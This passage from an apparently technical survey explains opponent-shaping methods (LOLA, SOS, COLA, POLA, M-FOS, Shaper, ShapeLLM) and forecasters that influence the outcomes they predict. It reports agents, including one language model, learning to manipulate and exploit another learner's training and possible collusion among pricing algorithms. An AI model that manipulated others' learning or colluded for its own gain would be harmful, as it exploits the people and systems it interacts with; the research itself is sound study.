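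Spreading the influence among many forecasters has a similar effect. In Treutlein and Hudson's model of a prediction market, the public forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. With the petrol response and squared error, a trader who holds 1% of the capital misreports by at most 0.003 in equilibrium, even though that trader takes into account how the forecast changes the outcome. The guarantee covers only small traders, so a large one can still pull the market's forecast away from the truth.

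The forecast still influences the outcome. A bank-run forecaster that starts at 55% and retrains will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% will drift up to 90%. Neither has any preference about bank runs, but the starting forecast changes how likely depositors are to face one. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge this influence. They think a forecaster that treats people's response as fixed is safer than one that accounts for the response when optimizing its score, because the first doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They consider it safest to ask only about things the forecaster cannot affect. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes having several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

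### When the response is strong

These assurances assume that the forecaster can find a stable point, which gets much harder when people respond strongly. Once εβ/γ is above 1, retraining can fail to settle. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that even approximating a stable point is then, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, so an efficient method of any kind is unlikely to exist. This holds when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, and even with squared-error loss and a linear response.

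The result concerns the worst case for models with many parameters. With a single probability, a forecaster could keep halving the interval in which the graph of R crosses the diagonal. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient method for cases where εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a margin that is tiny compared with the precision required. Outside those cases, a forecaster that takes the response as given may keep updating its model without settling, because each new model changes the outcomes again. Leading, which means accounting for the response in advance, can also be difficult. Earlier work had shown that when people adapt strategically to a classifier, finding the optimal model is computationally hard, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is also hard to find a model that is only better than those close to it.

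*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this difficulty by letting the forecaster randomize among models. A mixture is stable if, on average over the outcomes it produces, no single model would have done better. Stable mixtures exist even when a tiny change in the forecast can change the outcome sharply. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain if the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise. No single forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. But a forecaster that publishes 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half comes close, with an average loss of about 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed forecast on the same outcomes. The forecasts match the outcomes only on average, since each forecast is about 0.5 even though publishing it makes the event either certain or impossible.

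## Learning with opponent-learning awareness in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

The leading firm and the steering forecaster each chose a single number and accounted for the other side's full response. That becomes impractical when a policy has thousands of parameters and the other agent is still learning. LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, accounts for only the other agent's next learning step. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this was enough to lead pairs of selfish learners to cooperate instead of always defecting, although later work found several faults in the method.

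### From the naive update to the LOLA rule

A naive learner holds θ₂ constant when it updates θ₁. A LOLA agent starts instead by predicting how the other agent will learn. If the other agent is naive and uses step size η, its next step will be

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The LOLA agent then tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

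V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The last term is the size of the other agent's step multiplied by what each unit of that step is worth to agent 1. Both factors depend on θ₁, so differentiating the product gives two terms. Foerster and colleagues kept the one in which θ₁ changes the other agent's step and dropped the one in which θ₁ changes what the step is worth. Their rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

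The first term in the brackets is the naive update, and the rest is the correction. In the correction, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the other agent's parameters, and the cross-derivative ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how agent 1's parameters alter the other agent's incentive to make that change. The step size η sets how far the other agent moves in response to that incentive, and δ is agent 1's own step size. The correction therefore pushes agent 1 towards policies that give the other agent more incentive to learn in ways that benefit agent 1.

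A LOLA agent needs the other agent's payoff function and current parameters to compute the correction, whereas a naive learner that estimates its gradient from play needs neither.

### One learning step in the duopoly

In the duopoly, when each firm makes 40 units, each extra unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's profit by 40, so ∂V₁/∂q₂ is −40. Each extra unit from firm 1 lowers firm 2's gradient by 1, so the cross-derivative is −1. The correction is therefore +40η, compared with a response term of +20 for the leader that accounted for firm 2's full best response.

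The two agree when η is 0.5, because a step of half its gradient takes firm 2 to its best response. Learners usually take much smaller steps. With η = 0.1, the correction is only 4 when both firms make 40 units. Against a naive rival, the LOLA firm ends up making about 42.9 units and earning 1653, compared with the leader's 60 units and 1800. A naive rival that keeps learning will eventually cut half a unit for every unit firm 1 adds, but LOLA accounts for only the small part of that cut made in the rival's next step.

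The step size η is also a setting of the LOLA agent, and it may not match how the rival learns. If firm 1 uses η = 1, it keeps expanding until it makes 120 units, its rival makes none, and the price is zero.

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives several shaping methods from the Stackelberg leader's problem. Replacing the follower's best response with one gradient step gives LOLA, or a close variant that skips the first-order expansion. Replacing it with many steps gives a method called the Good Shepherd, which comes closer to what the leader would do but has to simulate the follower's learning for longer.

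### Why the correction favours tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. A reduced version of the repeated game shows what LOLA does with this. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability c after the other agent has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected, while agent 2 simply cooperates with probability p in every round. Over a long game their average payoffs are

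V₁ = −2 + 2p − [d + (c − d)p]

V₂ = −2 + 2[d + (c − d)p] − p

Agent 2's gradient is 2(c − d) − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate only if agent 1 is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

If agent 1 is naive, it never creates that gap on purpose. It treats p as constant, so cooperating only lowers its payoff. Its gradient is −p for c and −(1 − p) for d, so it lowers both. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, both agents drift towards permanent defection.

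The LOLA correction pushes c up and d down. Agent 1 gains 2 − (c − d) for each unit increase in p, which is always positive. Raising c strengthens agent 2's incentive to cooperate (cross-derivative +2), and raising d weakens it (cross-derivative −2). From the same starting point, agent 1's full gradient is −0.5 + 4η for c and −0.5 − 4η for d. If η is above 0.125, agent 1 learns to reward cooperation more and tolerate defection less. Once c − d exceeds 0.5, agent 2's own gradient points towards cooperation.

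Agent 1 becomes reciprocal because a reciprocal policy teaches the other agent to cooperate, not because it aims at tit-for-tat or the other agent's welfare. If η is too small, the correction cannot outweigh the immediate loss from cooperating, and a LOLA agent defects like a naive one.

### The 2017 experiments

Foerster and colleagues used the full policies with five probabilities, in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts 4% less than the one before. The expected payoff for policies this small has an exact formula, so the agents could compute their gradients without playing. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged a payoff of −1.98 per step, close to the −2 of permanent mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation. The reported rate of tit-for-tat was 20.8% for naive learners and 81.0% for LOLA agents.

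The 20.8% cannot be the share of naive pairs that cooperated through tit-for-tat, because if a fifth of the pairs had earned −1 and the rest −2, the average would have been about −1.8. Agents that always defect and agents that play tit-for-tat both respond to a defection by defecting, which may partly explain the 20.8%. The payoffs are a better measure of how often the agents cooperated.

When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled play, LOLA pairs did somewhat worse, averaging −1.17 with a tit-for-tat rate of 66.4%. Naive pairs stayed at −1.98.

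A separate experiment paired different kinds of learner. Each entry below is the average payoff of the learner named in the row.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

A naive learner is better off being shaped by a LOLA agent, because it gets −1.54 instead of the −1.99 it would get with another naive learner. The LOLA agent gains more, improving by 0.71 compared with the naive learner's 0.45. The naive learner is not misled, since cooperating more does increase its return against the policy it faces. But its update rule does not account for the fact that its partner's policy is partly a means of training it. It would get −1.04 if it also used LOLA.

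An agent does better by switching to LOLA whether its partner is a naive learner or a LOLA learner, which could lead to an arms race. A second-order LOLA agent expects its partner to take a LOLA step rather than a naive one. Against LOLA, it scored −1.17, worse than ordinary LOLA's −1.04, and lowered its partner's score to −1.14. It also did worse than ordinary LOLA against a naive learner, where its prediction was wrong. Foerster and colleagues found these results encouraging but did not prove that LOLA is safe from exploitation. They tested only learners that follow gradients, and left open whether an adversary that searches more widely could exploit a LOLA agent.

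In a prisoner's dilemma tournament, LOLA had the highest average payoff against four older learning algorithms, including two forms of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. It finished near the middle in repeated matching pennies, where there is no gain from cooperating. Two LOLA agents playing that game settled on the equilibrium of random 50/50 play 98.8% of the time, while naive learners kept adjusting to each other without settling.

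### The Coin Game, and what happened to its result

Five-parameter policies are much simpler than neural networks, so Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear one at a time. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents pick up every coin they can, each averages zero points.

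Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. When LOLA agents had direct access to each other's network parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour, averaged over 10 training runs. When they had to infer each other's policies from their moves, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate play.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Zhao, Grosse and colleagues report that the original code contained bugs, one of which gave the coin to the red agent whenever both agents reached it at the same time. They consider the original results irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA agents soon learned to take every coin, and training then became unstable. This was not a direct replication, because they also used a later version of LOLA, shorter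 episodes and larger networks. But their findings leave little support for the claim that the 2017 method reliably produces cooperation between neural networks.

### Leaving an equilibrium that the other agent is leaving too

At a Nash equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, the naive part of the LOLA update is zero but the correction usually isn't, so a LOLA agent usually moves away from the equilibrium. This may be right against a naive learner, since a leading firm has to leave the 40/40 equilibrium to earn more than 1600, but it becomes a problem when both agents do it.

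If both firms in the duopoly use the 2017 rule with η = 0.5, each expands output because it expects the other to cut back. They settle at 48 units each, with a price of 24. Each earns 1152, whereas two naive learners would each have earned 1600.

Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour "arrogant" and built a small game to isolate it. Two riders on a tandem face in opposite directions and push their pedals with forces x and y. Pushing against each other is costly, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards, so their losses are

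(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y

Naive learners stop once x + y = 1, where the two losses sum to zero. Two LOLA agents with a step size of 0.1 stop at x + y = 4/3. In 300 runs, their average loss was 4/9, compared with 0 at the equilibria. Each agent pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off, and both end up worse off than if neither had tried to influence the other.

When a LOLA rider is paired with a naive one, the expectation comes true. The naive rider keeps easing off and the LOLA rider keeps pushing harder, so the LOLA rider's loss keeps falling while the naive rider's rises without limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rule left a naive learner better off.

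Letcher and colleagues' repair, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), starts from LookAhead, which uses a stop-gradient to remove the shaping term but keeps the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped. LookAhead stays at equilibria, but in the prisoner's dilemma it mostly defects. SOS adds the shaping term back, multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1 that it recalculates at every step. It lowers p whenever full shaping would oppose the LookAhead direction too strongly, and shrinks p towards zero as the naive gradients vanish.

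An SOS agent thus shapes the other agent while both are still changing and stops doing so as they approach a resting point. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, SOS settles only where all the naive gradients are zero, and that it converges to such points if they are stable and it starts nearby. In their experiments, SOS removed the extra loss in the tandem game and learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, as LOLA does.

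A firm using SOS gives up some of what a leader could gain. At 40/40 both naive gradients are zero, so the firm stays there even if its rival is naive and would have given way. This is worse for the firm using SOS but better for its rival.

### Two LOLA agents mispredict each other

One explanation for the arrogance was that LOLA agents mispredict each other. Each expects the other to take a naive learning step, but when both use LOLA, neither does. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by correcting the predictions.

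The obvious correction is to use higher-order LOLA. Second-order LOLA models the opponent as taking a LOLA step, third-order LOLA models it as taking a second-order step, and so on. If the predictions converge, two agents at the limit predict each other correctly, but they don't always converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the dominant part of the predicted step doubles with each level.

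Willi and colleagues avoided the infinite climb by writing down what correct mutual prediction means. Let f₁ and f₂ be the steps the two agents take from any given pair of parameters. In terms of payoffs, the steps are consistent if

f₁ = η · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁ and f₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

where the derivatives include the effect of each agent's parameters on the other's step. Their method, COLA, trains a pair of neural networks to output steps that satisfy both equations as closely as possible, and then uses those steps to train the agents' policies. It found consistent steps for the tandem even where the climb through higher orders diverged.

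Consistency made learning more stable. In the game with payoffs −xy and xy, where naive learners spiral outward, Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and SOS also spiral outward if the step size is above 1. Linear consistent updates reach the equilibrium at any step size.

However, consistency did not eliminate the arrogance. Willi and colleagues prove that agents with consistent steps can still move away from every equilibrium of the tandem game, so a false model of the opponent cannot fully explain the problem. They describe it as fundamental to opponent shaping and still open.

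The choice of η strongly affected what all these methods learned. In the prisoner's dilemma with η = 0.03, every method defected, as expected from the reduced game above. With η = 1, COLA learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat with a nearly optimal total payoff. The methods also played an ultimatum game in which one player offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and the other can reject the unequal split and leave both with nothing. All the methods reached the unequal split at low η, and only COLA consistently reached the equal split at high η.

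In Chicken at high η, SOS and the first-order form of LOLA crashed, though the guarantees for SOS require small steps. Levi and colleagues explain why better approximations to leading might not help. They call a game non-coincidental if the outcome when both players lead is not a Nash equilibrium. Chicken and the duopoly are both non-coincidental, since two leaders crash in Chicken and drive the price to zero in the duopoly. In a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player picks a mixture of tit-for-tat and permanent defection, both leaders choose tit-for-tat, which is an equilibrium. LOLA's best-known success therefore came in a game where the two leaders' choices are compatible. The theory doesn't predict every case, since Willi and colleagues found that LOLA without the first-order expansion swerved in Chicken, as did COLA.

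COLA still needs the other agent's payoff function and parameters, its equations can have several solutions, and Willi and colleagues tested it only in small two-player games. Model-free shaping learns from experience how the other agent changes and makes no assumption about that agent's learning rule.

### The same policy written with different numbers

A gradient step depends on how an agent's parameters encode its policy, so two agents with the same policy but different encodings can behave differently after one step of the same learning rule. Zhao and colleagues found that, with LOLA, the encoding can determine whether agents cooperate at all.

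"Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tests LOLA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with three versions of the policy. The first has the usual five parameters, one for each situation an agent can face. In the second, one parameter also shifts the other four, though the same policies remain available. In the third, a neural network produces the five probabilities of cooperating. The table gives the probability of cooperating after training, averaged over 20 runs, in a game equivalent to the one used here. The paper proposes POLA to reduce LOLA's sensitivity to how the policy is parameterized.

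| | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Only the other defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, five parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, rewritten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| POLA, five parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| POLA, rewritten | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
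| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

LOLA learned perfect tit-for-tat with its usual parameters, but with the rewritten ones it learned to defect in the first round and to keep defecting after mutual defection. The neural-network agents also mostly defected when cooperating gave the other agent twice what the cooperator gave up, but when that ratio was four, they cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation.

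POLA, short for proximal LOLA, penalizes each update for how much it changes the agent's action probabilities. An ordinary gradient step instead maximizes a linear approximation of the payoff minus a penalty on the squared distance the parameters move. POLA also penalizes changes in action probabilities when it predicts the other agent's step. In its ideal form, agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it, even if their policies are parameterized differently.

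The ideal form of POLA usually takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. With neural networks that could remember the whole history of a game, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a player that always defected. LOLA agents often learned to defect permanently. In the corrected Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score. Each POLA update took up to 200 optimization steps, and each Coin Game run took about a day on one graphics processor.

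POLA also helps when an agent must infer the other's policy, because observing behaviour cannot reveal which parameters produced it. In one test with a rewritten model of the other agent, LOLA agents cooperated only 23% of the time after mutual cooperation, while POLA agents always did. LOLA did as well as POLA when the model was a neural network, so it does not always do worse.

No single method combines these repairs. Two POLA agents still mispredict each other, and COLA and SOS updates still depend on how parameters encode policies.

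Zhao and colleagues also point out that reciprocity is not always desirable, since it would amount to collusion if pricing algorithms learned it. Suppose the duopoly repeats and each firm makes 30 units for as long as the other does. Each then earns 1800, as much as a Stackelberg leader, and neither has harmed the other by shaping it. But buyers get 60 units at a price of 60, whereas two naive learners would have sold them 80 units at a price of 40.

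## A shaping agent against a learner that does not shape back

A naive learner does better against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, although the LOLA agent gains more. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and a shaper that plans further can take a much larger share. The other learner sometimes still does better than under mutual defection, but in other cases it gets less than it could have secured by defecting every round.

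### Extortion with a fixed policy

A player can take the larger share without learning anything during the game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relation between the two payoffs, whatever the other player does. A policy that depends only on the previous round is enough, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. With the payoffs used so far, an extortion strategy with factor χ enforces

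V₁ + 2 = χ · (V₂ + 2)

Mutual defection gives each player −2, so V₁ + 2 and V₂ + 2 are the players' gains over mutual defection. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the other player.

One such policy is to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the other player has cooperated, and always to defect after it has defected. Suppose the other player cooperates in a fraction p of the rounds, in any pattern. Over a long game, the extortioner then cooperates in (5/7)p of them. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so the average payoffs are

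V₁ = −2 + 2p − (5/7)p = −2 + (9/7)p

V₂ = −2 + 2 · (5/7)p − p = −2 + (3/7)p

The other player can change p, which moves both payoffs along a line but not off it. Its own payoff rises with p, so its best response is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then gets about −0.71 and the other player about −1.57, both better than the −2 of mutual defection.

| Chance of cooperating after the other cooperates | Factor | Extortioner's payoff | Other player's payoff |
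|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5/7 | 3 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| 4/7 | 10 | −0.57 | −1.86 |

As the chance in the first column falls towards 1/2, the extortioner's payoff approaches −0.5 and the other player's approaches −2. At 1/2 the other player gains nothing by cooperating. The other player also learns to cooperate more slowly when the extortion factor is higher. Switching from never to always cooperating raises its payoff by 3/7 when the factor is 3 but only by 1/7 when the factor is 10, so a gradient learner has a third as much incentive to start cooperating at the higher factor.

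Press and Dyson also found that a player can set the other's payoff regardless of what the other does. In the reduced game used to explain LOLA, this happens when agent 1 is exactly 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after agent 2 cooperates than after agent 2 defects. Agent 2's gradient is then zero, and its payoff is −2 + 2d, where d is agent 1's chance of cooperating after agent 2 defects.

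The extorted player need not have any false beliefs. It may know the extortioner's policy exactly and still find that cooperating gives it the highest score, as long as that policy stays fixed. Refusing starts to make sense if the extortioner might change its policy. Compared with giving in, defecting in every round lowers the extorted player's score by 0.43 a round and the extortioner's by 1.29. Press and Dyson conclude that a player that merely adapts to raise its own score should give in, and that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

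A naive learner has no such theory, so it gives in. In the experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people eventually cooperated about as often with an extortionate program as with a generous one. However, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that extortion would not last in a population.

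### Training across many of the other's updates

Press and Dyson derived extortion mathematically. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced M-FOS in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. M-FOS learned extortion from rewards, and they believe it was the first learning algorithm to do so.

M-FOS turns shaping into a larger game in which a single step is a whole episode of the original game. Both agents start with random policies and play an episode. The other agent then updates its policy by its own learning rule, while the M-FOS agent chooses the policy it will use in the next episode. After 100 such steps, training adjusts the rule by which M-FOS chooses its policies, so as to raise its total reward over all the steps. Apart from a small discount on later episodes, the objective is

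maximize V₁(π₁¹, π₂¹) + V₁(π₁², π₂²) + … + V₁(π₁¹⁰⁰, π₂¹⁰⁰)

where π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ are the two policies in episode t. The other agent's next policy depends on what M-FOS does now, so M-FOS can accept a poor episode early on if it leads to better ones later.

The Hi-C leader in the duopoly also learned from its own payoff, but it held each commitment until the follower had settled. M-FOS can change its policy after every episode, while the other agent is still adjusting to the previous policy, and this difference greatly affects the other agent.

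M-FOS is model-free in the sense that it does not need the other agent's gradients, payoff function or learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Lu and colleagues let it see the other agent's current policy, and they computed payoffs by formula instead of from sampled play. M-FOS had to rely on the other agent's actions only in the Coin Game.

### What M-FOS did to naive and LOLA learners

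Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best of many randomly varied candidates. Their main results give the better of the two for each opponent. M-FOS got −0.51 against a naive learner, which got −2.14, and −0.73 against LOLA, which got −2.09. The results for each training method are more mixed. Each cell below gives M-FOS's average payoff first.

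| M-FOS trained with | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.51 / −2.14 | −1.03 / −1.02 |
| Genetic algorithm | −0.75 / −1.69 | −0.73 / −2.09 |

When M-FOS was trained with PPO, it and LOLA came close to full cooperation, so the claim that M-FOS exploits LOLA depends on the results from the version trained with a genetic algorithm. The training method also affects how a naive learner does against M-FOS. A naive learner scored −1.98 against another naive learner, slightly worse than that against the PPO version of M-FOS, and better against the genetic version.

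The naive learner's score of −2.14 is surprising because a player that always defects can't get less than −2, so extortion alone could not push a best-responding player below that. M-FOS did it by exploiting the naive learner's small updates. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. When M-FOS defects, a learner that still cooperates half the time gets −2.5. The learner's next updates move it towards defection, but M-FOS starts rewarding cooperation again before it gets there.

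To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that sees M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best response before playing. M-FOS could no longer exploit the lag, but it still averaged −0.71. The two players' payoffs, plotted against each other, lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they would under extortion. An extortioner with a factor of 3 also gets −0.71 from a fully cooperative partner, though this may be a coincidence. The most any leader could get from a perfect best-responder is −0.5, because the follower can always secure −2.

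In matching pennies, M-FOS earned an average reward of 0.20 against a naive learner by leading it through a repeating cycle of strategies and anticipating each change. LOLA averaged only 0.02 because it drifted towards the equilibrium, where both players choose at random.

The results were different in Chicken, where Lu and colleagues set the penalty for a crash at 100. M-FOS got 0.97 against a naive learner, which got −1.03, but against LOLA it got −0.94 and LOLA got 0.87. LOLA tends to go straight after its first update, and M-FOS started from a random policy, so LOLA was effectively committed first. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5, so moving first helped more here than being able to plan a hundred steps ahead.

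The method can also benefit the other learner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes a version of M-FOS that maximizes the average reward of both players instead of its own. This version led every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation, where each player receives a reward of −1.

### Shaping in larger environments

M-FOS uses one component to choose a policy and another to play it, which makes it hard to train in complicated games. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) merged the two into a single recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. Their method, Shaper, keeps this memory between episodes and clears it only at the end of a trial. The network can therefore react both to the other agent's last move and to how that agent has changed since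 the trial began.

In one test, the other agent stopped learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, so rewarding it for cooperating could no longer change its policy. Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen policy and averaged −0.8. A version whose memory was cleared after every episode didn't adjust and averaged −1.25.

Shaper could severely exploit a naive learner. In a long but finite prisoner's dilemma, Shaper scored about −0.1 per round and the naive learner −2.8, close to the −3 a player gets for cooperating with a constant defector.

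The result was almost the reverse in a grid world called "IPD in the Matrix". Two agents with a limited view walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one hits the other with a beam, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its coins that are "cooperate" coins. Two naive learners trained together earned 5.56 each per episode. When a naive learner trained with Shaper instead, it earned 21.49 and Shaper earned 22.44.

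Shaper achieved this by limiting the other agent's options. Early in each trial, it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, and left mostly cooperate coins behind. The naive learner collected those, earned some reward from the resulting rounds, and learned to keep collecting them. Khan and colleagues define shaping as acting to manipulate a co-player's learning dynamics. By that wording, this counts as manipulation, even though it nearly quadrupled the naive learner's reward.

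The other agent can score low even when a shaper has taught it nothing. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent could take every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner had nothing to learn from. They recommend checking that a new learner can still make progress against an experienced naive agent. Centring the beginner's view of the grid on its own position helped. They also consider the Coin Game a poor test of memory, because the positions of agents and coins often reveal who has just defected. A shaper with no memory did about as well there as Shaper.

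### A language model that shapes another

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these methods to language models under the name ShapeLLM. Both players are copies of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, small enough to train on one graphics processor. Each prompt contains the possible moves, their payoffs, and an instruction to answer with a single letter, such as C or D. Any other output is penalized as an illegal move.

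The shaper's prompt also includes a running tally of the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", which the naive model's prompt lacks. Garcia Segura and colleagues use counts because a full transcript would make the prompt longer every round. The counts leave out the order of events, so the shaper has to use cumulative totals to infer how the other model is changing.

The naive model updated after each 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after a trial of five episodes. Both used PPO, and five copies of the game ran in parallel. After 200 to 300 rounds of training, each pair played 100 evaluation games of 20 rounds. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the training and evaluation with several random seeds.

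The payoffs differ from those used earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The table shows average rewards per round after training. Its last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows the highest average reward the shaped learner could have guaranteed itself, whatever the shaper did.

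| Game | Two naive models, each | Shaper | Shaped model | What the shaped model could guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

#### The exploitative games

In the prisoner's dilemma, both models cooperated often at first. The shaper quickly cut its cooperation to a level that kept the naive model cooperating, stayed there for a while, then slowly cooperated less until it defected nearly all the time. Extortion can't produce a result this lopsided. With these payoffs, an extortioner facing a best-responder earns at most 3.67, because the best-responder can always get 1 by defecting.

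The evaluation took place after training, so the 3.96 describes a naive model that had not yet learned to stop cooperating. It doesn't show how long the model would have kept cooperating. If the model had continued learning against a shaper that almost never rewarded it, its own gradient should eventually have pushed it towards defection.

In matching pennies, the naive model lost nearly every round, although it would have broken even by choosing at random. Its play must have become almost perfectly predictable to the shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues had also cut the naive model's learning rate to a tenth of the rate used in the other games, because naive models otherwise settled on fixed moves instead of near-random play. With the lower rate, two naive models stayed close to zero against each other. But a slow learner is easier to stay ahead of, so the lower rate may have made the exploitation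 more complete.

In Chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if they crash, each loses 5. When two naive models played, one always ended up going straight and the other swerving, but the roles varied between runs, which is why the average payoff was 2. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, and the naive model learned to give way. The shaper made the kind of commitment a leader makes in Chicken, but did so through the other model's training.

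#### The cooperative games

In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Nine out of ten pairs of naive models settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The shaper needed no special motive to bring this about, since it also did best when both hunted stag.

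In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the naive model's payoffs unchanged. The naive model could still gain in any single round by defecting, but every run with a shaper reached mutual cooperation.

They had also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating then gives the shaper a higher reward in a single round whatever the other learner does, so the equilibrium is for the shaper to cooperate while the other defects. A shaper that cooperates unconditionally gives the other learner no reason to cooperate. M-FOS avoided this outcome when trained on average reward, perhaps because it learned over a much longer horizon.

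#### How robust the results are

The naive models' starting habits made little difference to the shapers' scores. A small language model's choices depend on which letters stand for its moves, so Garcia Segura and colleagues searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for labels that made the model initially cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, newly trained shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99, while these opponents earned 0.07 or less. The shapers earned at least 0.96 in matching pennies and at least 2.95 in Chicken. Their scores also stayed high in evaluation games of 50 and 100 rounds.

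Changes to the prompt mattered somewhat more. When the prompt gave the payoffs as a table, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the naive model's rose to 0.53. When the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, both models started out cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs they never tried anything else. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to add a reward for exploration before shaping worked in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Even then, both players kept swerving in one of the five Chicken runs.

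In another check, one of two naive models received a tally of outcomes, to test whether the extra information alone would produce the same results. The tally made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the model with the tally initially got 2.60 against 1.38, but this advantage depended on how the two models started. With different letters for the other model's moves, the model with the tally got 1.00 and the other got 3.00. The check rules out a larger prompt as the explanation. But because the tally was cleared after every episode and the model was still trained on one episode's reward at a time, the check can't separate the effect of remembering earlier episodes from the effect of being rewarded for later ones.

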